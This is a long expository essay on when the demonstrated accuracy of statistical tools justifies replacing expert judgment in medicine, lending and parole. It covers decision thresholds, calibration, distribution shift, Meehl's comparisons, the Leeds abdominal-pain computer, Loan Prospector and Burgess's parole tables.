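# When Demonstrated Accuracy Has Justified Ceding Human Judgment to Algorithms

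## What it means to hand a decision to a statistical tool

A statistical tool is a fixed rule, score or trained model that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction or a decision. Parole boards use such tools to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, lenders to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals to estimate whether a patient has a disease or will develop one. In the older method, expert judgment, a trained person weighs the facts in their head. A decision is delegated to the tool when the tool's output settles it without a person deciding first, whether in every case or in a defined class of cases. The usual argument for delegating is that the tool has predicted at least as well as the experts. People now make a similar argument about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions to complete multi-step tasks as well as making predictions.

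Before a tool's output replaces a person's decision, somebody must show that the tool is accurate. But even an accurate prediction does not settle what to do about it, and the tool's accuracy was measured on a particular set of cases, which may differ from the cases that come next.

### From a prediction to a decision

Suppose a tool estimates that a woman with an ovarian tumour has a 10% risk of cancer. Somebody must still choose a threshold, the level of risk at which doctors will intervene, before the estimate can determine her treatment. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) similarly argues that a bank's forecast of repayment affects an applicant only when a rule turns it into a loan or a refusal, and that a rule that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at another.

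The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works this out for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. It scores each outcome by the percentage of patients who would die or suffer severe harm: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors found and treated, 5 for an unneeded operation, and 0 for a harmless tumour left alone.

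Call the woman's risk *p*. Intervening then has an expected cost of 15*p* + 5(1 − *p*), and leaving her alone costs 95*p*. Intervening is cheaper once 80*p* exceeds 5(1 − *p*), where 80 is the benefit of catching a real cancer (95 minus 15). Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + benefit of a caught case) = 5 / (5 + 80) ≈ 6%

So the woman with a 10% risk has the operation, although nine in ten women with her score have no cancer. Weighing the two errors differently can lead to the opposite choice. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) considers whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence or leave it. Its main results assume that wrongly removing a kidney is half as bad as wrongly keeping it in. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 0.5), so a kidney stays in sequence only if the probability that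 it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

Developers often skip this step and pick whichever threshold classifies the most cases correctly. For ADNEX that threshold is 31%, and the woman with a 10% risk would go home. Wynants and colleagues object that this method implicitly treats a missed cancer and an unneeded operation as equally bad, which people rarely believe. A threshold reflects a value judgment even when a computer finds it, and *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) makes this point against the idea that automated decisions are neutral. The harm from each kind of error can also differ between people. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls it curious that guidelines on preventive treatment for breast cancer use a threshold that ignores a woman's age and other illnesses.

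The threshold for acting on a prediction can matter as much as the model that makes it. In 2026 a new US guideline on cholesterol replaced the calculator that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of heart attack and stroke, and lowered the risk thresholds for prescribing statins. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimates the two effects separately. With the new calculator, PREVENT, and the old threshold of 7.5% 10-year risk, about 10.4 million fewer adults would take statins or qualify for them. Lowering the threshold to 5% brought back about 7.4 million, for a net fall of 3 million. The guideline also has a weaker tier of recommendation, which counts risk over 30 years as well as 10. Under that tier the total was 20.8 million higher than under the matching tier of the old guideline, and more accurate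 prediction cannot settle which tier to follow.

### How much authority the tool gets

At the lowest degree of delegation, the tool only advises. PREVENT, for example, estimates a patient's 10-year risk, and the clinician and patient make the decision. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the guideline recommends treatment from a risk of 5%. Between 3% and 5%, a statin is reasonable after the clinician and patient have discussed it. They may also consider family history, which the equations leave out, or a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries.

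Michigan's parole system goes further, because the score determines the outcome unless a person decides to depart from it (an override). The state scores each prisoner on factors such as the offence, criminal history, conduct in prison and age. As the Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Parole of McBrayer* (2023) explains, a score of +3 or more means a "high probability of parole", and the board must usually grant it. To refuse, the board must give substantial and compelling reasons in writing. For most prisoners whose offences date from December 2018 or later, the Michigan Legislature's *Corrections Code of 1953* limits those reasons to eleven circumstances, among them a threat to harm someone and a pending felony charge. The score need not include a statistical estimate of the prisoner's risk, though the law allows the corrections department to count one. The department must also check its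 parole guidelines against parolees' reoffending at least every two years.

In parts of England's skin-cancer service, software can close some cases alone, whereas in Michigan a person still handles every file. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions after a family doctor has made an urgent referral. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a specialist looking at the image. If it labels the lesion cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of patients. With more than 650,000 urgent referrals in 2023/24, that would be nearly 200,000 people a year if every service used it.

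A dermatologist can correct a false alarm, but a patient whose cancer DERM classifies as benign gets no second opinion, only advice to come back if the lesion changes. Evidence about these missed cancers therefore matters most. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has allowed this use for a three-year period while the company gathers more evidence, but requires a health professional to review the results of patients with black or brown skin, for whom there is little data.

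A decision is fully delegated to a statistical tool when no one can reverse the result. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes this distinction for automated credit decisions, classifying them as supervised if staff can override them afterwards and as "human-out-of-the-loop" if staff cannot.

*Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses a finer scale of ten levels. At one level, the system acts once a user approves. At the next, it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time, so if the user is too busy to respond, the action goes ahead only at the second of these levels. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a taxonomy for billing codes, similarly separates software whose recommendation a clinician must accept or reject from software that proceeds unless a clinician stops it.

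The FAA standard also advises that automation should do no more than suggest an action when uncertainty and risk are greater. DERM's unsupervised discharges arguably break this cautious rule, so anyone defending them has to use figures about errors.

### What the accuracy figures measure

A positive case is one in which the disease, default or new offence actually exists or occurs. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, illustrate both with a blood test for prostate cancer. Of 499 men with significant cancer, the test flagged 489, a sensitivity of 98%. Of 1,663 men without it, the test cleared only 263, a specificity of 16%, so either figure alone would give a badly wrong impression of the test.

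Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold, so a risk model has no single sensitivity, as Wynants and colleagues point out. At a threshold of 6%, ADNEX has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61%; at 31% they are 88% and 85%, and at 50% they are 76% and 90%.

Discrimination avoids the problem because it is only about how well the tool ranks cases. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.0. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model gives each of 100 women a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 should turn out to have it.

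A tool can have one of these properties without the other. Halving every risk from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the woman with a 10% risk now shows 5%, which is under the 6% threshold, and she misses her operation. Giving every patient the average risk produces predictions that are calibrated but useless for telling patients apart. Which property matters more depends on the job. A hospital filling 100 places on a programme with its highest-risk patients needs good ranking. A hospital that treats everyone above a cost-based threshold needs calibration as well, because the threshold formula assumes that a predicted 6% risk really is 6%.

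All these figures should come from validation, which means testing the tool on cases not used to build it. Performance on the original data tends to look too good, and Wynants and colleagues want independent data from the population in which the tool will be used. *Beyond AUC*, a review for cancer specialists, adds that a model with a high AUC but poor calibration and no net benefit over existing practice is not ready for the clinic. Validation also requires known outcomes, which lenders and parole boards see only for the borrowers they approved and the prisoners they released (the problem of selective labels). A short run of correct decisions is also weak evidence about rare errors.

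### Three ways the cases can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which a tool was validated and the cases on which it is now used. Its three main forms differ in what has stayed the same.

The mix of cases may change while the relation between the facts of a case and its outcome stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. For example, a specialist heart centre sees sicker patients than a family doctor does, but two people with the same age, cholesterol and other risk factors may well have the same risk in either place.

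Prior probability shift occurs when the base rate (the share of cases that are positive) changes but positive cases look the same as before. For example, a smaller share of patients with chest pain are having a heart attack at a family doctor's office than in an acute cardiac unit, though the heart attacks may produce the same symptoms in both places.

The relation between facts and outcome may also change, which is called concept shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common example. An applicant is then more likely to default than one with the same income and payment history was last year, and nothing on the application form shows this.

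*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that the direction of cause and effect determines which accuracy measures these shifts affect. In prognosis, the recorded facts, such as cholesterol, typically help cause the later outcome, so a new mix of patients leaves a well-calibrated model well calibrated but usually changes its AUC. In diagnosis, the disease typically causes the recorded symptoms, so a new base rate upsets calibration but leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUC unchanged. For example, a model developed at a hospital where half the patients have the disease will overstate the risk in a clinic where a fifth do.

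If a tool's AUC and calibration both hold steady at a second hospital, that is weaker evidence of robustness than if one had changed, because it suggests that the two hospitals had similar patients. A list of successful validations may therefore be weaker evidence than its length implies.

The argument assumes that the underlying relation does not change. When only the base rate has changed and the new one is known, *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how Bayes' theorem can correct the predictions. There is no such general correction for concept shift, because the relation has changed in a way nobody yet knows. The direct way to find out how it has changed is to look at new outcomes, which is the reason for revalidation, or repeating the validation on newer cases while the tool is in use.

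### The same test at two base rates

A change in base rate can do harm even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be applied to 1,000 cases from each of two populations.

| | 20% of cases positive | 5% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alarms (80% of positives) | 160 | 40 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 10 |
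| Negative cases | 800 | 950 |
| False alarms (10% of negatives) | 80 | 95 |
| All alarms | 240 | 135 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 160 / 240 = 67% | 40 / 135 = 30% |

The positive predictive value, in the last row, falls by more than half because when the condition is rarer, there are fewer real cases to find and more negative cases that can set off false alarms.

The percentage of correct answers does not show this. In the first population, the test is right 880 times in 1,000 (160 correct alarms and 720 correct all-clears). In the second, it is right 895 times, so it looks better by that measure. At this lower base rate, a rule that never raised an alarm would be right 950 times, though it would miss every positive case.

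Compared with never raising an alarm, using the test in the second population catches 40 cases and adds 95 false alarms, so it is worth using only if the benefit of catching a case is more than about 2.4 times the harm of a false alarm (95 / 40). That harm depends on how much of the decision is delegated. If a clinician looks at each flagged patient before anyone acts, a false alarm may take only a few minutes of the clinician's time, and the test is easily worth using. If the alarm itself sends the patient to surgery, each false alarm does far more harm, and the same test with the same accuracy may not be worth using.

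## Experts and formulas compared on the same cases

The most direct way to find out whether a statistical formula predicts better than a person is to give both the same cases. The expert writes down a prediction for each case, a clerk or computer applies the formula to the recorded facts, and a researcher later checks both predictions against the outcome. Since the cases are identical, neither method can look better just because its cases were easier.

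*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes an early study, published by the psychologist Sarbin in 1943, in which college counsellors and a formula predicted the grades of new students. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had the same information, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, but the formula was significantly better for men, accounting for 8% more of the variation in grades.

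### Meehl's argument and the evidence that followed

By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, the earliest a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed them in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts. (Meehl credited one study to the experts, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.)

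Meehl compared two ways of combining facts and did not dispute the facts that experts collect. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient is withdrawn, or a psychiatrist's impression of someone's character. In a 1941 study by Wittman, psychiatric staff predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The competing scale added up 30 ratings, including speculative impressions of the kind psychiatrists form, such as whether a patient's character was "anal" or "oral". Grove and Meehl give the results by outcome group, which combine to about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists.

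Meehl also had to argue that clinicians must choose between judgment and a formula when the two conflict, even if they use both, as many said they did. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) counts this argument among his main contributions. For example, if a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts failure, the school must either admit or reject the applicant.

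The largest test of Meehl's conclusion is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies. It included studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of both experts and formulas. Grove and Meehl explain that it excluded studies in which the two methods judged different people, and comparisons in which experts could decline to judge hard cases while the formula had to predict them all. In most of the included studies the expert had more information than the formula, and the formula never had more than the expert.

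That left 136 studies. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Grove and Meehl called a difference decisive if it was at least as large as the difference between getting 50% and 60% of predictions right. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the experts. In other analyses of the data, the share of studies substantially favouring the formula was as low as 33%, and the share substantially favouring the experts was as high as 16%. Training and experience made little difference to how experts compared with the formula, and the 8 studies that favoured experts had no obvious feature in common.

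A later meta-analysis covered only predictions by mental health practitioners. It found 67 studies from 56 years of research, and in the most rigorous of them formulas were 13% more accurate than practitioners. The size of the advantage varied with the type of prediction and with how much information the practitioners and formulas had.

The usual result is a modest lead for the formula or a tie. Grove and Meehl count a tie as a win for the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a US veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. The lower cost is a reasonable argument for delegation, but it assumes that the two methods make errors of similar seriousness, and a single accuracy figure cannot show whether they do.

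### Why simple formulas do well

One reason is that a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, while a person may weigh a failed exam heavily one day and lightly another. Psychologists have isolated this effect by fitting formulas to experts' past judgments, without using any outcomes. These formulas can only copy the experts' habits, yet a meta-analysis found that they predicted better than the human judges. They leave out the experts' day-to-day variation, much of which is evidently noise.

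A formula's weights also come from past outcomes. A statistician can calculate from past students' results how much an aptitude test adds to a prediction once the school record is known, whereas a counsellor has to guess from the students they remember. Interviews may make the guess worse. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the information included a clinical interview.

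The exact weights matter less than one might expect, however. Grove and Meehl cite work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others showing that formulas with equal weights, or even randomly scrambled ones, do remarkably well. A small example shows why. Suppose two test scores, put on the same scale, have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and the best formula gives the first score twice the weight of the second. The correlation between this formula and a plain sum of the two scores is

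(2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5) / √(7 × 3) = 4.5 / 4.58 ≈ 0.98

where 7 and 3 are the variances of the weighted and unweighted sums. If the best formula has a correlation of 0.50 with later grades, the plain sum has one of 0.50 × 0.98, or 0.49. Almost nothing is lost, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so both formulas rank them in much the same order.

The method depends on choosing relevant facts, knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and putting them on a common scale. If one adds a test mark out of 800 to a grade average out of 4, the grades have almost no influence, which may be why Grove and Meehl found that sums of raw scores did less well than fitted formulas. Still, the result partly explains why the experts did worse than formulas. Experts often know which facts matter, but a formula as crude as a checklist can make better use of them.

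### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but somebody learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. No one should then trust the formula. A broken leg is too rare for a researcher to have included it in the formula, but many different rare facts together could affect a good number of cases.

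Grove and Meehl reply with arithmetic. When the expert and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. For yes-or-no predictions, exactly one of them is right in each of those cases. If they disagree in a share *d* of all cases, and the expert is right in a share *q* of the disagreements, then

expert's accuracy − formula's accuracy = *d*(2*q* − 1)

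Suppose an expert and a formula disagree on 20 cases out of 100, and the formula gets 70 right overall to the expert's 66. Then the expert was right in only 8 of those 20. Whenever experts do worse than a formula overall, they are wrong in most of their disagreements with it. People remember the times they correctly spotted an exception to the formula and forget the times they saw an exception that wasn't there.

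A real broken leg differs from most exceptions that experts see, because anyone can verify it and everyone knows its effect. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability from new evidence, shows how strong an exception must be to overturn a prediction. The odds that the professor goes to the cinema start at 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1. To bring them below even, the new fact must be more than 5.25 times as common among similar people who stay at home as among those who go. A hip cast easily meets that threshold, but an impression that the professor looked tired probably would not.

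Grove and Meehl acknowledge that this arithmetic doesn't separate an expert's deliberate exceptions from disagreements that arise because the expert weighed the usual facts badly or inconsistently. The deliberate exceptions could be right more often than not, even if the disagreements as a whole are not. In that case the best policy would be to follow the formula but allow an occasional override for a clear reason. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds. The comparisons therefore show that unaided experts seldom beat formulas, but not whether an expert who sees the formula's answer can improve on it.

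### Medical rules and the two kinds of error

Formulas compare less favorably with experts in medicine. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies that compared diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment on the same patients, for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. Every rule had to be derived statistically from an earlier or different group of patients, so all the results count as validation. The review compared how many patients each method cleared of disease and how many of those patients actually had it, rather than combining all errors into one accuracy figure.

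Rules and doctors missed a similar proportion of cases in 36 of 46 comparisons, and in 9 of those the rule cleared more patients than doctors did. The rule missed a larger proportion in 8 comparisons. It missed a smaller proportion in only 2, and in both it cleared fewer patients and so raised more false alarms.

Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences between doctors and formulas come from thresholds. In a study of about 8,000 emergency patients who might have had a clot in the lung, a rule called PERC caught 96% of clots and doctors caught 71%, but PERC cleared only 24% of the patients, while doctors cleared 67%. In another large study, which compared doctors with a score called Wells at thresholds that cleared about the same share of patients, doctors caught 69% of clots and Wells caught 68%. Lowering the ADNEX threshold for ovarian tumours also catches more cancers but clears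 fewer patients.

This review may have found so little advantage for formulas partly because some of the studies that reported similar results were too small to detect a difference. Poor study design is a less likely explanation. Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, but a common problem was that researchers may have known the diagnosis when they applied the formula, which would have favored the formulas.

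How the doctors collected information may matter more. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, they recorded their findings in a structured way before giving their opinion, and these were often the same findings that the rule used. A doctor who has just worked through the right checklist may already have some of the advantages of a formula. A large British trial of a diagnostic computer offers evidence that this can happen.

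### The Leeds abdominal pain computer

Around 1970, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. Doctors often had to decide quickly between appendicitis, which needs an operation, and pain that would go away by itself. The program used Bayes' rule. For each disease on a list, it took the share of patients who have that disease and multiplied it by how often people with the disease show each of the patient's symptoms. It then divided by the total for all the diseases:

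P(disease | symptoms) = P(disease) × P(symptom 1 | disease) × P(symptom 2 | disease) × … / (sum of the same product over every disease)

In the first trial, 85 patients turned out to have appendicitis and 149 had "non-specific" pain with no apparent cause. As an invented example, suppose one symptom occurs in 60% of appendicitis cases and 15% of non-specific ones, and another in 70% and 20%. Appendicitis then scores 85 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 35.7, and non-specific pain scores 149 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 4.5. If these were the only two possibilities, the chance of appendicitis would be 35.7 / 40.2, or 89%. The multiplication assumes that the symptoms are independent among people with the same disease. If two symptoms usually occur together, the program counts the same evidence twice and its probabilities become too extreme.

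The trial ran for 11 months in 1971 at the General Infirmary in Leeds. A later commentary by Hasman describes it as a real-time comparison of human and computer diagnosis in 304 patients. The team gave the program the findings of the registrar (a mid-ranking surgeon) who first saw the patient, and hid the program's answer from the doctors. In most cases an operation later revealed the true diagnosis.

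The program's most probable diagnosis was correct in 279 cases (91.8%). The most senior doctor to see each patient was correct in 242 (79.6%), and the registrars, whose findings the program used, were correct in 77.0%. The senior doctors had some advantage in the comparison because they often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The team also counted ten cases as failures for the program because the patient's disease was not on its list or the doctors could not agree on the findings.

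The errors differed in seriousness as well as number. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior doctors recognised 75. Six patients whom doctors had first classed as having non-specific pain waited more than eight hours for the decision to operate. The program would have sent six patients with non-specific pain for needless surgery, while surgeons performed more than 20 such operations. The program made fewer mistakes of both important kinds, which is about as good a result as a same-case comparison gets. Its developers still presented it as an aid to doctors and did not propose that it should make the diagnosis.

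### What happened in other hospitals

In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) reported a much larger trial in eight centres, with de Dombal again among the investigators. They compared 4,075 patients seen before the system arrived with 12,662 seen while doctors were using it. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, correctly diagnosed 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

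Some of these doctors had only a structured form for recording symptoms, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors who also had the computer reached 64.8%, so more than half of the improvement appeared with the form alone. Those who received feedback on their results as well averaged at least 68% in every hospital. In Leeds, too, the doctors' own diagnoses improved while the system was in use, seemingly because of the discipline of using it, but got worse after it was withdrawn.

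The trial compared two periods and did not randomise patients, so other changes in the hospitals could have contributed. Adams and colleagues checked that the mix of patients was similar and introduced the parts of the system at different times in some hospitals, which makes this less likely. Deaths also fell, from 1.20% to 0.92%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Three years later, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was less accurate than the doctors, and Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

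These results look like a collapse from 92% to about half, but the figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Setting | Whose diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds surgical ward, 1971 | Program | 91.8% |
| Leeds surgical ward, 1971 | Most senior doctor | 79.6% |
| Eight centres, before the system | First doctor | 45.6% |
| Eight centres, with the system | First doctor | 65.3% |
| Eight centres, without "obvious" cases | Program | 68.2% |
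| Three Scottish hospitals | Program | 48–59% |
| Three Scottish hospitals | Amended program | 56–62% |
| Three Scottish hospitals | Doctors | 65% |

The 65.3% is the accuracy of junior doctors who had the system available, so it is not comparable with the program's 91.8%. The 68.2% is the program's own accuracy, but it excludes patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious to the doctor. Including them raises the figure to a little over 70%. That figure and Sutton's range of 48 to 59% are comparable with the 91.8% from 1971 because they all measure the program's own accuracy. The program did become less accurate when it moved, by roughly 20 percentage points in the English trial and more than 30 in Scotland.

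Part of the explanation may be that the program's accuracy depended on the doctor's examination of the patient. Adams and colleagues point out that registrars took part in the original study, while theirs relied on more junior doctors. If a junior doctor fails to notice that a patient's abdomen is rigid, the program calculates from incorrect information.

The patients were different too. A doctor had already admitted those on the Leeds ward and sent many others home, while several of the later hospitals used the program in their emergency departments. In *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) studied the program in the emergency department of the same Leeds hospital. They had to leave out 341 of 1,537 patients because their pain had lasted more than a week, had another identifiable cause or had already gone.

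The later figures look even weaker given the base rate. About 49% of the 1971 patients had non-specific pain, compared with about 64% at the three main emergency departments in the English trial. Anyone who diagnosed every patient at those departments with non-specific pain would have been right almost as often as the program was across the whole trial, but would have missed every case of appendicitis. Burst appendixes and needless operations are better measures of whether the system helped, and the English trial had encouraging results on both. But the trial measured doctors working with forms, feedback and a computer, so it supports giving doctors all three and doesn't support letting the program decide alone.

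The Leeds case is also a problem for Grove and Meehl's argument that a formula should usually stay ahead of experts when it moves to another clinic. They reasoned that a formula that beats experts by 20% in several places could lose 10% in a new one and still be ahead. The Leeds program began with a lead of 12 points, measured in one hospital, and lost more than that. Grove and Meehl's advice to tally the formula's hits and misses in the new clinic holds up better, and a supervised clerk can do this during ordinary work.

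### Loan Prospector against human underwriters

The best-known comparison in lending comes from Freddie Mac, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders. Its Loan Prospector software, introduced in 1995, rates an application as "accept" or "caution". Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, restate and extend a comparison that two of them had made earlier with a colleague, Perry. It covers nearly 1,000 mortgages that a large lender made in 1993 and 1994 under an affordable housing programme. Human underwriters had rated the loans without the software. The researchers ran the same loans through reconstructed versions of Loan Prospector and checked which borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind by mid-2001.

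The table shows the four combinations of ratings. A delinquency figure of 1 is the average for all the loans.

| Software | Underwriters | Share of loans, 1995 version | Delinquency, 1995 version | Share of loans, 2000 version | Delinquency, 2000 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |
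| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |

When the two disagreed, the software was clearly more accurate. Loans that only the 1995 version accepted went bad at a fifth of the average rate, while loans that only the underwriters accepted went bad at 1.75 times the average. A footnote implies that the average was about 10%, so the rates were roughly 2% (about 5 of 200 loans) and 18% (about 50 of 275).

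Across all the loans, those the underwriters accepted went bad slightly more often than those they marked "caution" (about 1.03 and 0.96 times the average rate), so their ratings contained no useful information about risk. This may reflect a lack of skill, but it may also reflect selective labels, because the sample leaves out the applicants whom the lender turned down. If underwriters are good at spotting hopeless applications but poor at ranking the rest, a sample of approved loans measures only how well they rank. The loans also came from one lender's special programme, and underwriters may do better with ordinary mortgages.

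The underwriters accepted 52% of the sample, the 1995 software 45% and the 2000 software 87%. The loans accepted by the 2000 software still went bad less often than those the underwriters accepted, at 0.70 times the average rate. When Gates and colleagues ran applications from 2002 through successive versions of the software, the acceptance rate for low- and moderate-income households rose from about 52% with the 1995 version to 83% with the 2002 version. They attribute the increase to better prediction.

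Better prediction can explain only part of the increase in accepted loans. In the original sample, the 2000 version accepted about 43 more loans in every 100 than the 1995 version did, and the delinquency rate in this added group works out at about 1.2 times the average. The newer model picked out the safer part of what the older one had marked "caution", but somebody at Freddie Mac must also have decided to accept loans of above-average risk. The test of the 2000 version is also weaker because its developers could have learned from loans made in the same years, or even from these loans, while the developers of the 1995 version could not have used outcomes that had yet to happen.

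Freddie Mac had a large stake in the result. All three researchers worked there, and the company owned the data and the software. In 1996 it had assured US Senator Carol Moseley Braun in writing that its models would be more accurate than human underwriting. Inside Mortgage Finance, a trade publication, reported that the original study could be pivotal for new class-action lawsuits against Freddie Mac and its competitor Fannie Mae. None of this makes the results wrong, and the gap between 2% and 18% is too wide to dismiss. But outsiders could not inspect the full model or choose a different sample of loans. Gates and colleagues also cite a study in which strict use of another lender's scoring model led to more refusals for poorer applicants.

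### When people start to rely on the tool

In the 1971 Leeds trial and the Freddie Mac study, the formula's answer did not affect any decisions. The surgeons did not see the program's conclusions, and no borrower in the sample of affordable loans got a mortgage because of Loan Prospector. Researchers need this separation to tell the expert's judgment from the formula's. But it means they are observing people who do not rely on the tool, whereas people do rely on it once they delegate decisions to it.

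A registrar who expects the computer to make the diagnosis may examine the patient less carefully, and the program depends on that examination. A mortgage broker who learns which applications the software accepts may start sending applications designed to pass. Sanders and colleagues caution that a diagnostic rule may perform differently when doctors use it to support their own judgment. The difference, for better or worse, could be larger than the roughly 10% by which formulas typically beat experts.

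The Freddie Mac comparison also covered only loans from 1993 and 1994, which the researchers followed only until 2001. It could not show how well the software would sort people who applied ten years later, under different loan terms and in a different housing market.

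## Parole and credit scores validated on past outcomes

Comparisons like Freddie Mac's are rare because they require the experts' predictions as well as the outcomes. But prisons and lenders keep records of the people they have released or lent to, so a researcher can test a statistical tool on thousands of old cases without consulting an expert. Parole and credit scores gained most of their authority from such tests. The records describe earlier people and conditions, however, and they omit anyone whom a parole board kept in prison or a lender turned away.

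### How an experience table works

An experience table gives the past failure rate of people with each score. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) compares it to a life insurer's table of deaths by age. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published an influential early example, based on the records of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons.

Burgess sorted the parolees by 21 factors, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality, and calculated how often the people in each category had violated parole. A parolee got one point for belonging to any category with a violation rate below the overall average. Burgess then added up each person's points, put people with similar totals into groups, and calculated a violation rate for each group. This is the table for 1,000 of the men:

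| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

About 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, and the AUC is roughly 0.79. This figure probably overstates the table's accuracy, because Burgess used the same men to assign the points and to calculate the violation rates.

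Some of the factors were opinions about the prisoner. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) lists a "social type" with labels such as "hobo" and "ne'er-do-well", along with race or nationality, mental age and a psychiatrist's view of the prisoner's personality. Stevenson and Cox argue that early risk assessment grew out of eugenic criminology, which blamed most crime on inherited defects, though they do not think this history automatically condemns today's tools. They add that almost all the information dated from around the time of sentencing. Only a prisoner's punishment record could reflect any change since then, so the score could rank men by risk but was of little use for deciding when one had reformed.

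Prison psychiatrists had also made predictions about parolees, and Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's figures. Two psychiatrists were right about 85% and 80% of the men they expected to succeed, slightly better than the 76% for Burgess's method. But they were right about only 30% and 51% of the men they expected to fail, compared with 69% for Burgess's method. The table above gives the same 76% and 69% if six points or fewer counts as a prediction of failure (681 of 890 men and 76 of 110).

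If a board had refused parole to everyone whom the less accurate psychiatrist expected to fail, 70 of every 100 men it held would have kept to their parole. The psychiatrists could also decline to predict doubtful cases, while the table had to classify everyone, but the table had the advantage of familiar cases. Meehl thought it safe to favour the statistical method, and the gap on predicted failures is large enough to make that reasonable.

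Even so, the table reduced errors only modestly. Suppose a board expected all 1,000 men to succeed. It would be wrong 285 times. If it instead expected failure from everyone with six points or fewer, it would miss 209 violators and wrongly suspect 34 other men, for 243 errors. The proportional improvement is

(285 − 243) / 285 ≈ 15%

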